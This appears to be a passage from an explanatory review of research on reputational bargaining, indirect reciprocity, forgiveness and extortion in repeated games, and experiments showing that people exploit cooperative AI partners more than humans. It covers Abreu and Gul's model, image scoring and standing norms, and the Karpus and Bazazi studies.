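Demanding a little more helps player 1, but a demand of 0.8 wipes out her tenfold advantage in reputation. Player 2 would get only 0.2 by giving in, so he loses little by waiting. Player 1's concession rate therefore drops to 0.05 per week, and her reputation grows so slowly that player 2's catches up.

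Patience also strengthens a player's position. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as obstinate players become very rare. If there are also many possible obstinate demands for a player to imitate, the players' shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates. A player whose money loses value twice as fast as her opponent's gets one third of the sum.

The ordinary players in this model hold out opportunistically, waiting only because the other side might give way. An ordinary player who was sure that her opponent was obstinate would accept his terms immediately. The model therefore leaves out the defensive response that made a tough reputation a disadvantage in the label experiments.

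### Do people bargain this way?

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the theory by running Abreu and Gul's game in the laboratory. Participants first made demands, then entered a concession stage if the demands were incompatible. The researchers also built obstinate types into the game, so participants had a known kind of stubbornness to imitate.

Participants imitated obstinate types, as the theory predicts. Someone who could have bargained flexibly often had a reason to make the same demand as an obstinate type and wait. Some participants in the experiment did the reverse and opened with demands that gave obstinate types what they wanted. If an obstinate type demands 0.6, such a person asks for 0.4 from the start. These people are the easiest targets for a bluff, because the bluffer does not have to wait.

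Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) note in *Reputational Spillovers* that participants also made more aggressive demands and had longer conflicts than the theory predicts. They interpret this as a sign that there was effectively more obstinacy in the laboratory than the rules of the game had introduced. Some participants may have been stubborn by nature or unwilling to reward a demand they thought unfair. Others may have overestimated how soon their opponents would give in.

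Whichever explanation is right, long conflicts are a bad sign for anyone who hopes to profit from toughness. In the model, holding out after the opening moment just breaks even when opponents concede at the predicted rate. If they concede more slowly, giving in is better than holding out.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that people imitate obstinate bargainers when some are present. It gives less support to the model's account of how much they gain by doing so. The experiment's rules also introduced the obstinacy, whereas a business negotiator has to make others believe in it.

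Delay also appears to be common outside the laboratory. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite data from eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets buyers and sellers haggle. Only about a third of those negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and many ended without a deal. This fits a war of attrition, but a buyer and seller may also fail to agree because the item is worth less to the buyer than to the seller.

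### When a tough negotiator can threaten to go to court

In Abreu and Gul's model, a player can build a reputation only by waiting. In many real disputes, a party can also threaten to bring in a judge or an arbitrator. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) adds this option. Players who can back their demands with evidence never give in, and they go to court as soon as they have collected it. The others can wait, concede or bluff by threatening to go to court anyway. The opponent must then accept the demand or pay to have the court decide, and the court will rule against a bluffer whose opponent has evidence.

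Being able to threaten court can harm a player. If someone with a good case would have gone to court by now, a player who hasn't looks more likely to be bluffing, and her reputation grows more slowly than it would without a court. When players without evidence are expected to threaten more often than players with it, silence is a good sign and makes her reputation grow faster. If evidence is very quick to collect, the harm from silence outweighs any benefit, and a player without evidence settles immediately on the opponent's terms.

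Giving both sides quick access to a court can be even worse. In some of the possible outcomes, neither side ever becomes certain whether the other is tough, and the dispute can go on indefinitely. Toughness is therefore most useful when a tough person and a bluffer would act alike. Any easy action that only a tough person would take makes it harder for a bluffer to pass as tough.

Ekmekci and Zhang's model also predicts a sudden drop in the rate at which disputes end, because a bluffer stops issuing ultimatums once the opponent's reputation is strong enough. They report this pattern in salary arbitration in American baseball and ice hockey. This gives the model some support, but other features of arbitration, such as fixed hearing dates, might also produce sudden changes.

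### One reputation, two opponents

Many negotiators deal with several parties at once. A government in debt may bargain with different groups of creditors, or a company with two unions, and each group can see what the others get. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser extended Abreu and Gul's model to a central player who bargains with two opponents at the same time. The opponents do not bargain with each other, but both see every concession. The central player is either obstinate in both disputes or ordinary in both.

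This last assumption means that she cannot give way to only one of them. A concession to the first opponent proves that she is flexible, so her reputation falls to zero in the other dispute and she has to give in there immediately. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser compared the results with those of two separate negotiations in which neither opponent learns about the other:

| Who starts with the strongest reputation for obstinacy | Central player | Stronger opponent | Weaker opponent |
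|---|---|---|---|
| **The central player, or both opponents equally** | No change | No change | No change |
| **One opponent, with the central player in between** | Loses | Loses | Gains or no change |
| **One opponent, with the central player no stronger than the other** | No change | Loses | Gains |

The top row supports the claim that toughness pays. A central player whose reputation is at least as strong as both opponents' keeps her whole advantage even when each opponent is watching the other dispute. But in this model, publicity never makes the central player better off than she would be in two separate negotiations, whereas the chain store's reputation became more valuable with every additional town.

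The middle row weakens the claim. Suppose the central player, who has a 0.1 chance of being obstinate, is still bargaining with the opponent whose chance is 0.01, but also has a dispute over an equal sum with someone whose chance is 0.2. Demands and discount rates are the same as before. If there were no second dispute, the weak opponent would give in at once with probability 0.9. The second dispute lowers that probability to 0.8, and the central player's expected total from the two disputes falls from 0.98 to 0.96.

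In other cases the central player has to yield, even to an opponent with a weaker reputation. Suppose she has a 0.02 chance of being obstinate, and her opponents have chances of 0.08 and 0.01. In a separate negotiation, the weaker opponent would yield to her immediately with probability 0.5. When both disputes are public, he no longer yields immediately, and she yields immediately to both opponents with probability 0.29. Her expected total falls from 0.9 to 0.8, while the weaker opponent's expected share rises from 0.40 to 0.46.

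The reversal happens because the stronger opponent doesn't need to concede at first. While the central player waits, both settlements are delayed, but only the weaker opponent might give in. If the two disputes are over equal sums, he has to concede twice as fast as usual to make waiting worthwhile for her. Every week that he holds out is then stronger evidence that he is obstinate, so his reputation can overtake hers. If it would otherwise do so, she has to concede with some probability at the start to catch up.

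When the dispute with the strong opponent involves more money, the weaker opponent must concede even faster, and the central player is more likely to be the one who yields at the start. A small union can therefore benefit from a company's larger fight with another union. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that the same mechanism may help small creditors who refuse to settle with a government, but they do not test this with data.

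The central player's loss remains even when everyone's chance of being obstinate shrinks towards zero, as long as the ratios between those chances stay the same. Some of the other arrangements Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser tried were worse for her. If she bargains with her opponents one after the other, she may have to concede at the start even when all three reputations are equal. The same is true if an opponent can see that the other dispute has ended but not who gave in. An obstinate central player never concedes, so any settlement makes her look less obstinate, even if her opponent backed down.

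Keeping the details of a settlement secret can thus damage a tough reputation more than publishing them. A company that uses one LLM agent to negotiate with all its suppliers would face this problem if the suppliers told each other about their negotiations and assumed that the agent followed the same policy with everyone. The company could avoid the problem by using different policies in different negotiations, but only if the suppliers knew this.

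### Fixed sums and joint gains

In these bargaining models, the players cannot increase the sum they are dividing. They can lose money through delay, but not by missing a profitable trade because an opponent refuses to say what he needs. In the label experiments, beginners who expected toughness reduced the joint gains by refusing to say what they needed. The theory and the experiments therefore do not contradict each other, and each is a poor guide to the other's setting.

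In the worked example, a demand of 0.6 gave the stronger player an expected 0.58 of a fixed sum of 1. If open discussion let the two sides trade concessions across issues and raise the total to 1.16, an equal split would also give each of them 0.58. If such trades could add more than 16%, a reputation that made the other side secretive would leave her worse off. She could do better still by finding the trades first and then bargaining hard over the larger total, but a counterpart who expects hard bargaining may not help her find them.

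The gas-station exercise is an even clearer case, because a seller who insisted on his price would get no deal, however patient or believable he was.

The label in the experiments also suggested a skilled tactician rather than an obstinate person. In Abreu and Gul's model, a tactician is an ordinary player who would pretend to be obstinate. If player 2 were certain that player 1 was a tactician, player 1 would have no reputation for obstinacy and would have to give in first. A reputation for clever hard bargaining might therefore make an opponent more guarded without convincing him that resistance is useless.

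A reputation for having a fixed limit would be more useful. For example, a buyer might publish its budget rules and have a record of walking away from every deal that broke them. The other side can then predict which demands will fail and has less reason to suspect a trick. Even this buyer would do well to be rigid only about the total price and stay flexible about delivery dates and other terms on which both sides could gain.

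## When does a record of cooperation invite exploitation?

If a buyer has refused every deal that broke her budget rules, the next seller can work out her limits from those refusals. An agent that has always cooperated has no such refusals in its record. It may be an unconditional cooperator, or it may be a conditional cooperator that nobody has yet tried to cheat, and the records would look identical. Whether a selfish partner gains by exploiting the agent depends on which kind it is, and the partner's choice depends on whether it can tell from the record.

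### Defecting against each kind of cooperator

Suppose the same two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and after every round there is a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability, of another round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a continuation probability of 0.8 gives five rounds on average. Neither agent knows in advance which round will be the last. If they did, the backward reasoning from Selten's chain-store game would rule out cooperation here too.

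An agent facing an unconditional cooperator expects 2/(1 − δ) points if it always cooperates and 3/(1 − δ) if it always defects, so defecting is better at every value of δ. A longer relationship gives the exploiter more rounds in which to collect the extra point, so it does not protect the cooperator.

Now suppose the partner cooperates until the other side defects once, and then defects for good. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. An agent that defects gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good when

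2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. If another round is at least as likely as not, even a completely selfish agent does best to cooperate. With a continuation probability of 0.8, the expected totals are:

| | Partner cooperates unconditionally | Partner never forgives |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent always cooperates** | 10 | 10 |
| **Agent always defects** | 15 | 7 |

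The partner's record before the agent's first move can be the same in both columns.

### A clean record that hides the type

This example is invented for illustration and does not come from the literature. An agent is about to deal with a partner whose record shows only cooperation, and the continuation probability is 0.8. Among partners with such records, a share *p* would retaliate permanently after one defection, and the rest always cooperate. The agent knows *p* but not which kind of partner it has.

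Cooperating earns 10 either way. Defecting earns 7 if the partner retaliates and 15 if it does not, so the expected total is

7*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 − 8*p*

The agent therefore does better by exploiting its partner when *p* is below 0.625. Even if 60% of partners with clean records would retaliate, defecting earns 10.2 on average. Defecting here is purely opportunistic, since the agent is sure its partner will cooperate in the first round.

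Retaliators also lose when they meet such an agent. A retaliator gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 instead of 10. It would have been safe if the agent had known that it was a retaliator. Being willing to retaliate is therefore not enough to protect an agent when too many others with the same record do not retaliate.

For other continuation probabilities, the critical share is 1/(2δ). It falls as relationships get longer, but it never drops below one half.

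A longer clean record can make an agent a more attractive target for exploitation. Suppose 80% of agents entering a market are retaliators, which refuse to cooperate with known defectors, and the other 20% are unconditional cooperators. Suppose also that one in twenty of the partners they meet is a known defector. A retaliator has only a 36% chance of meeting no defector in its first twenty encounters, while an unconditional cooperator always keeps a clean record. Among agents with twenty clean encounters, the share of retaliators is therefore about 59%, already low enough to make exploitation worthwhile. After fifty clean encounters, it is about 24%. In a market with no defectors, the share would stay at 80%, because retaliators would never have a reason to refuse cooperation.

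A few defections against known defectors would protect an agent better than a perfect record of cooperation, provided that future partners can see whom it defected against. An agent could also announce its rule in advance, although an announcement is easy to fake. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won both. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* lists clarity and a readiness to retaliate among the qualities he found in successful strategies. Clarity helps because a partner that can see the rule has no reason to test it.

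### Image scoring

A victim cannot retaliate against an agent it will never meet again, so among strangers the threat of retaliation has to come from third parties. Theorists usually study this with the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount *c* to provide a recipient with a larger benefit *b*. The prisoner's dilemma above is two donation games played at once, with *c* = 1 and *b* = 2.

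In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a version in which no pair meets twice and each donor becomes a recipient in the next round. They show that self-interested agents always defect if only the donor and recipient see what happens. If everyone can see every action, and donors help only recipients who have never defected, cooperation can last provided that *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*, where *γ* is the value today of a point earned next round. A donor gives up *c* now and receives *b* a round later, so helping is worthwhile when *γb* is at least *c*. With the payoffs used here, the threshold is again one half. Public reports from recipients can replace direct observation if the recipients tell the truth. But universal defection is still possible, because an agent gains nothing from a good reputation if nobody acts on it.

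Nobody helps a defector under this rule, but it doesn't specify how to treat a donor whose only refusal was to a known defector. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave the simplest answer, which is to treat that refusal like any other. Every player starts with an image score of 0, gains a point for helping and loses a point for refusing. Each player's strategy is a number *k*, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least *k*. Players with a very low *k* cooperate unconditionally, and those with a very high *k* defect. Those in between are discriminators, who cooperate conditionally based on reputation.

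In one simulation, 100 players each had an average of 2.5 interactions per generation and then left offspring in proportion to their winnings. After 166 generations, the only strategy left was to help anyone with a score of 0 or more. Players had a negligible chance of meeting the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity could not have produced this result.

Cooperation also required players to consider the recipient's score. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who looked only at their own scores, fewer than 0.1% of interactions were cooperative. Concern for one's own reputation cannot support cooperation if nobody treats people with bad reputations differently. In another version, players considered both scores. When everyone saw every interaction, the most common strategy was to stop helping once one's own score reached 1. When only some players saw each interaction, the most common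 strategy was to keep helping until the score reached 4, because some good deeds would go unnoticed.

Discriminators also need to know enough about the people they meet. Cooperation is stable only if

*q* > *c*/*b*

where *q* is the probability of knowing the other player's score. For *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, a donor must know the record of more than half of its recipients. This is harder in a large group. When about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, but 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, separate the problem of unseen actions from that of missing information about reputations. A shared log of LLM agents' past deals could reduce both.

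A more basic flaw of image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged, is that a discriminator who refuses to help a low scorer loses a point herself and may later go without help because of it. She would often do better to help the defector and keep her score. The beta score has the same flaw, which is why it ranked an unconditional cooperator above a conditional one that had met the same partners. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring cannot support cooperation when players sometimes make mistakes, because a mistaken refusal lowers a good player's score and those who then refuse to help him lower their own.

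### How unconditional cooperators weaken everyone's protection

When Nowak and Sigmund allowed occasional mutations, their populations never stabilized. Discriminators replaced defectors, unconditional cooperators gradually became more common among the discriminators, and then defectors returned to exploit them. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without any unconditional cooperators.

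Unconditional cooperators can spread when there are no defectors. Everyone helps everyone, so they earn exactly as much as discriminators, who would refuse to help a defector, and their numbers drift at random. Their weakness shows only when a defector appears. Discriminators then enforce cooperation by refusing to help the defector, and lose points for it. Unconditional cooperators are second-order free riders in the sense that they keep their scores while benefiting from whatever protection the discriminators provide.

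Nowak and Sigmund calculated how many discriminators a population needs in a simpler model, where a player's image depends only on his last action. Defectors cannot invade a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators as long as the share of discriminators is above

*c*(2 − *w*) / (*bwq*)

where *w* is the probability of another round. With *c* = 1, *b* = 2, *w* = 0.8 and full information, this comes to 0.75. If more than a quarter of the population cooperates unconditionally, defectors can take over. If players know only 90% of the scores, the required share of discriminators rises to 0.83.

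An owner who sets up an LLM agent to cooperate with everyone may therefore accept occasional losses, but this choice also harms other owners. Their agents face more defectors than they would if every agent retaliated, and more partners willing to defect on the chance that an agent with a clean record won't retaliate.

### Standing and the leading eight

A better scoring rule has to distinguish refusing to help a cooperator from refusing to help a defector. The economist Robert Sugden's idea of standing does this. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains that everyone starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone else in good standing. Refusing to help someone who has lost it doesn't hurt the refuser's own standing. Panchanathan and Boyd found that standing, unlike image scoring, keeps cooperation stable when players make mistakes. Standing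 requires more information than image scoring, because an observer must know the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action.

Standing belongs to a larger family of strategies. Suppose reputations are either good or bad, and a judgement can depend on what the donor did, the donor's reputation and the recipient's. A strategy then combines a rule for judging others with a rule for when to help, which gives 4,096 possible strategies. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched these in *How should we define goodness?* (2004) and found eight that maintain cooperation, now known as the leading eight. All eight treat helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. They also let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without losing her good reputation.

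Norms differ in how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient. Under simple standing the donor stays good, but under stern judging or consistent standing the donor becomes bad. These stricter norms address second-order free riding directly, since an unconditional cooperator loses its good reputation as soon as it helps a known defector. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies every stable norm, including the leading eight, for the case where everyone shares the same opinion of each player, allowing for several kinds of error.

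People do not seem to follow these norms very closely. Milinski and colleagues tested whether people use scoring or standing by planting a player in each group with secret instructions never to help. Tewolde and colleagues cite the results of that experiment as evidence that simple rules based only on a person's own actions describe human behaviour better. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, gave people everyday scenarios and asked them to judge someone who refused to help a person with a bad reputation. Participants considered the refusal neither good nor bad and withheld judgement.

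That answer resembles a norm called Staying, which *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) had proposed three years earlier. Under Staying, when the recipient has a bad reputation, the donor's own reputation stays the same whether or not it helps. An agent can therefore retaliate against defectors without harming its reputation, but a soft agent can also keep helping them without becoming less trusted.

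### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on each player's reputation. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues instead let each player keep a private list of who was good and who was bad. Each onlooker had a 90% chance of seeing an interaction, and anyone who learned of an action mistook help for refusal, or the reverse, 5% of the time.

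A single mistake can spread even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Suppose one player misperceives an action and wrongly concludes that an honest supplier is bad. She refuses to help the supplier, as her norm requires. Everyone else thinks the supplier is good, so they see an unprovoked refusal and mark her as bad. Their own refusals to help her then look unprovoked to anyone who missed the episode. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) describes how one such error can lead to many conflicting opinions.

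Stern judging, one of the most successful norms when information is public, does especially badly here. Its followers end up assigning reputations at random, so they can no longer tell a cooperator from a defector. Under judging, another of the eight norms, everyone eventually considers everyone else bad.

Four of the norms also let defectors gain good reputations by refusing each other, because these norms reward a bad player for refusing another bad player. In a population with equal numbers of defectors, unconditional cooperators and followers of one of these norms, the followers considered between 31% and 50% of defectors good, depending on the norm.

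Hilbe and colleagues then let players imitate those who earned more. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost. Each norm competed separately against unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. The table gives the share of time each strategy prevailed.

| Norm | The norm | Unconditional cooperation | Unconditional defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consistent standing** | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
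| **An unnamed norm (L1)** | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% |
| **Staying** | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| **Judging** | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| **The other four, including simple standing and stern judging** | under 1% | about 0% | over 99% |

The figure for judging is misleading, because its followers thought everyone was bad and never cooperated. With L1 and Staying, the cycle from the image-scoring simulations came back. Unconditional cooperators displaced the norm's followers, and defectors then displaced the unconditional cooperators. Consistent standing survived well, but even with this norm the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. Raising the benefit of cooperation did not always help, because unconditional cooperators invaded more easily when the benefit was very high relative to the cost.

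These results depend on players forming their opinions independently. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms that fail under private, noisy information may work if people discuss what they saw and agree on a verdict. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes scoring reputations on a finer scale than good or bad, so that one mistaken report does less damage. A shared log would help LLM agents agree about what happened, but they could still disagree about whether a logged refusal to cooperate was justified, and a conditional cooperator could then gain a reputation as a defector.

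### How much forgiveness is safe?

Mistakes also disrupt cooperation between two agents who meet repeatedly. If both follow grim trigger, one accidental defection ends their cooperation permanently. If both follow tit-for-tat, the victim defects in the next round, the other agent retaliates in the round after, and they alternate defections until another accident breaks the pattern. While they alternate, each averages 1.5 points a round instead of 2.

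Generous tit-for-tat reduces the damage. It always returns cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability *g*. The most it can forgive without making defection profitable is

*g* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}

Here *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection, *T* from defecting against a cooperator and *S* from cooperating with a defector. The first expression is the highest *g* at which a partner can't gain from a single defection. The partner gains *T* − *R* now and, with probability 1 − *g*, is not forgiven and loses *R* − *S* in the next round. The second is the highest *g* at which the partner can't gain by defecting in every round, which earns an average of *P* + *g*(*T* − *P*). With *T* = 3, *R* = 2, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, both expressions equal 1/2.

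Two agents that each forgive half of the other's defections recover quickly from an accidental one. The accident leads to only one retaliatory defection on average, because each further retaliation is half as likely as the one before.

However, 1/2 is the upper limit for a relationship that goes on indefinitely. At exactly 1/2, a selfish partner averages 2 points a round whatever it does, so it has no reason to cooperate. If it always defects, it leaves the forgiving agent with 0.5. When the relationship may end, the limit is lower because retaliation may come too late. With a continuation probability of 0.8, an agent can forgive at most 37.5% of defections, so it must retaliate against at least 62.5%. This equals the critical share of retaliators in the constructed illustration because a selfish partner compares the gain from defecting with the probability of retaliation, whether that probability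 comes from one partner's random choices or from not knowing which kind of partner it faces.

Forgiveness also reduces what an agent loses by testing whether a partner retaliates. Suppose the retaliators in the illustration follow tit-for-tat instead of grim trigger. An agent can defect in the first round, cooperate in the second and see how the partner responded. If the partner retaliated, the agent goes back to cooperating and expects 9.4 points in total, slightly less than the 10 it would have earned without the test. If the partner did not retaliate, the agent defects from the third round on and expects 14.2. Testing raises the agent's expected total unless more than 87.5% of clean-record partners are retaliators, compared with 62.5% when retaliation was permanent.

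A public record of such tests would discourage them, because an agent that defected without provocation would damage its reputation with everyone else. Forgiveness is therefore safer where partners can see each other's past conduct, and riskier for an agent that deals with many partners in private. No fixed amount of forgiveness is likely to suit every market. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in all kinds of settings.

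### Extortion

An exploiter can also target partners who would stop cooperating with an outright defector. In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies for this. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two sides' long-run payoffs. An extortioner uses this to make its gain above the mutual-defection payoff a multiple of its partner's gain.

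With the payoffs used here, one simple rule makes the extortioner's gain twice as large. The extortioner always defects after its partner defects, as in tit-for-tat, but cooperates with a probability of only 0.8 after its partner cooperates.

| How often the partner cooperates | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Half the time** | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| **Always** | 2.2 | 1.6 |

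The partner earns more by cooperating more, so one that adjusts its behaviour only to increase its own points ends up cooperating all the time. It gets 1.6 points a round, which is less than the 2 it would get from fair cooperation but more than it could get by fighting back. Plain defection would earn 3 against an unconditional cooperator, so extortion is most useful against partners who adapt and can be expected to give way.

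An extortioner's record can look good. After 100 rounds with a partner that always cooperates, the extortioner would have cooperated about 80 times, which gives a beta score of 0.79. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the definition of extortion requires a precise algebraic relationship between a player's probabilities of cooperating. An observer with only a short record of a player's moves would struggle to tell extortion from honest mistakes.

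Extortion fails against a partner that does not adapt. If the partner follows strict tit-for-tat, the extortioner's first unprovoked defection starts a round of retaliation that eventually leaves both sides defecting permanently, with 1 point each. The partner would have earned 1.6 by giving in. The contest resembles Abreu and Gul's bargaining game, where the player who seems more likely to be obstinate has the advantage. A partner that forgives half of all defections gets 1.5, while the extortioner gets 2, no more than it could have earned by cooperating.

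Extortioners also do badly against each other, because two of them end up defecting permanently. They get 1 point each, whereas two fair cooperators get 2, so extortion becomes less profitable as it spreads. *The Art of War* reports that Stewart and Plotkin found some strategies from Press and Dyson's wider family very successful in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. It also cites Adami and Hintze, who showed that such strategies are generally unstable in an evolving population but can be effective if a player can identify its opponents and treat each type differently. Access to other agents' records would make that possible. An extortioner could cooperate fully with other extortioners and known retaliators, and defect unprovoked only against partners whose records show that they eventually give in.

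## Do people who defect against AI partners do so from distrust or to take advantage?

People often cooperate less with a machine than with another person, which researchers call the machine penalty. They may defect to protect themselves because they doubt that the machine will cooperate. Or they may expect it to cooperate and see an easy gain, as some negotiation students did when they faced a soft opponent.

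*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) separated distrust from the desire to take advantage by asking participants what they expected of their partner or by letting them choose after the partner had cooperated. In nine experiments, 1,975 people in the United States each played one game once, for money, with either another participant or an AI. The AI was a simple script, programmed to cooperate as often as people in the same role had cooperated with one another.

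### Games that separate fear from greed

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself and nothing for her partner. Because the first player has already moved, the second player cannot be taking the 100 to protect herself.

Players in these experiments could earn 100, 70, 30 or 0 points in the prisoner's dilemma. Chicken is similar, except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Someone who expects a partner to defect in Chicken does best by cooperating, so distrust of the AI should have made people cooperate with it more. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation earns each player 100 points and defecting guarantees 50, so a selfish player would defect only out of doubt about the partner.

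| | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| **Trust, second player** | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| **Chicken** | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. People cooperated significantly less with the AI when they could profit by defecting against a cooperative partner, as in the prisoner's dilemma, in Chicken and as second players in the Trust game. They did not cooperate significantly less as first players in the Trust game or in the Stag Hunt, where fear is the main reason to defect. The Stag Hunt result also counts against the idea that people mainly want to beat machines, because a player who defects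 against a cooperator in that game finishes ahead of the partner but earns fewer points than by cooperating.

The prisoner's dilemma is the least clear case, because somewhat fewer people expected cooperation from the AI than from a human. In the published counts, about one in six of those who expected defection cooperated anyway, whether their partner was a human or the AI. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI. If people had expected cooperation from the AI as often as from humans, they would have cooperated with it about 38% of the time instead of 36%. Lower expectations explain only about a fifth of the gap in cooperation between human and AI partners.

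The last experiment tested how people respond to an act of kindness. The first player could stop or continue, and then the second player could do the same. Continuing could not earn the second player more than stopping, and it risked leaving them with nothing. If both continued, the first player chose between an equal split and taking everything. Of those who reached this choice, 43% shared with a human and 22% with the AI. People who took everything from the AI also felt significantly less guilty than those who took everything from a person.

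People may have exploited the AI because they saw no victim. The instructions in the main experiments did not mention anyone who would receive the AI's points. In some of the follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken they cooperated more than before, which the researchers attributed partly to people exploiting the AI less and partly to their being more cautious during the pandemic. An unnamed institution is still a rather abstract victim. When an LLM agent negotiates for a small business, the owner of the business bears the loss, and people might hesitate more to exploit the agent if they knew who the owner was.

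The instructions may also have shaped participants' expectations by saying that the AI was being developed to care about outcomes much as people do. Other follow-up experiments left this description out, and participants still did not expect less cooperation from the AI than from a human.

### The same games in Japan

Japanese participants treated the AI much more like a person than American participants had. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) gave translated versions of the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma to 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American data. The AI was again a script that cooperated at the same rates as humans.

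In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players cooperated with a human and 56% with the AI, compared with 75% and 34% in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated with humans 41% of the time and with the AI 42%. They were, if anything, slightly less confident than the Americans that the AI would cooperate, so greater trust cannot explain why they exploited it less.

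The title of the American paper, which described humans in general as keen to exploit benevolent AI, now looks too broad. Among people in Japan who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% cooperated with a human and 61% with the AI. That gap was not significant, but the results do not rule out a modest level of exploitation. The same calculation for the American data gives 73% and 42%. The difference between the countries was significant when Karpus and colleagues combined the two games, but not in the prisoner's dilemma alone.

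Japanese participants who had exploited the AI also reported more guilt than Americans who had done so, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7. Anticipated guilt may stop some people from defecting, but these ratings don't measure it, because participants gave them after they had defected and seen the result.

### Sorting defections by what people expected

People can defect against AI partners only slightly more often than against humans, yet do so for different reasons. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people in the United Kingdom play ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. Labels described each partner as a human or a bot and, in eight of the rounds, also as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Every partner was in fact a program that cooperated or defected at random.

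Participants cooperated with supposed humans 52% of the time and with supposed bots 49% of the time, not a significant difference. In each round they also predicted their partner's choice, and Bazazi and colleagues used these predictions to classify the motive for each defection. They counted a defection as exploitation if the participant had predicted cooperation, and as "mutual defection" if the participant had predicted defection, regardless of what the partner then did. Exploitation made up 29.5% of defections against humans and 40.6% against bots.

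This classification only roughly matches the distinction between opportunistic and defensive responses. A selfish player would defect whatever she expected her partner to do, so her prediction alone would determine her category. Participants also entered their choice and their prediction on the same screen, so someone who wanted to defect could excuse it by predicting that their partner would defect.

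The share of defections that count as exploitation also depends on how many people expect cooperation in the first place. The gender results, which combine human and bot partners, show how misleading this can be:

| | Female partner | Male partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of defections classed as exploitation** | 48.6% | 18.4% |
| **Participants who expected cooperation** | 73% | 40% |
| **Share of those participants who defected** | 28% | 28% |

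The first row comes from Bazazi and colleagues, and the other two follow from their published percentages. Participants who expected cooperation were equally likely to defect against either gender. They appear to exploit women far more often because they expected women to cooperate much more often.

The difference between human and bot partners is better supported. About 85% of the participants who cooperated had expected cooperation in return. If that share was the same for both kinds of partner, about 24% of participants who expected a human to cooperate defected, compared with about 33% of those who expected a bot to cooperate. These figures are estimates, but the difference is in the same direction as in the American experiments.

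Bazazi and colleagues think that giving the bots a gender helped close the overall gap in cooperation. That explanation relies on a comparison with earlier studies, which also differed in country, year and design.

### Groups in which nobody can single out the AI

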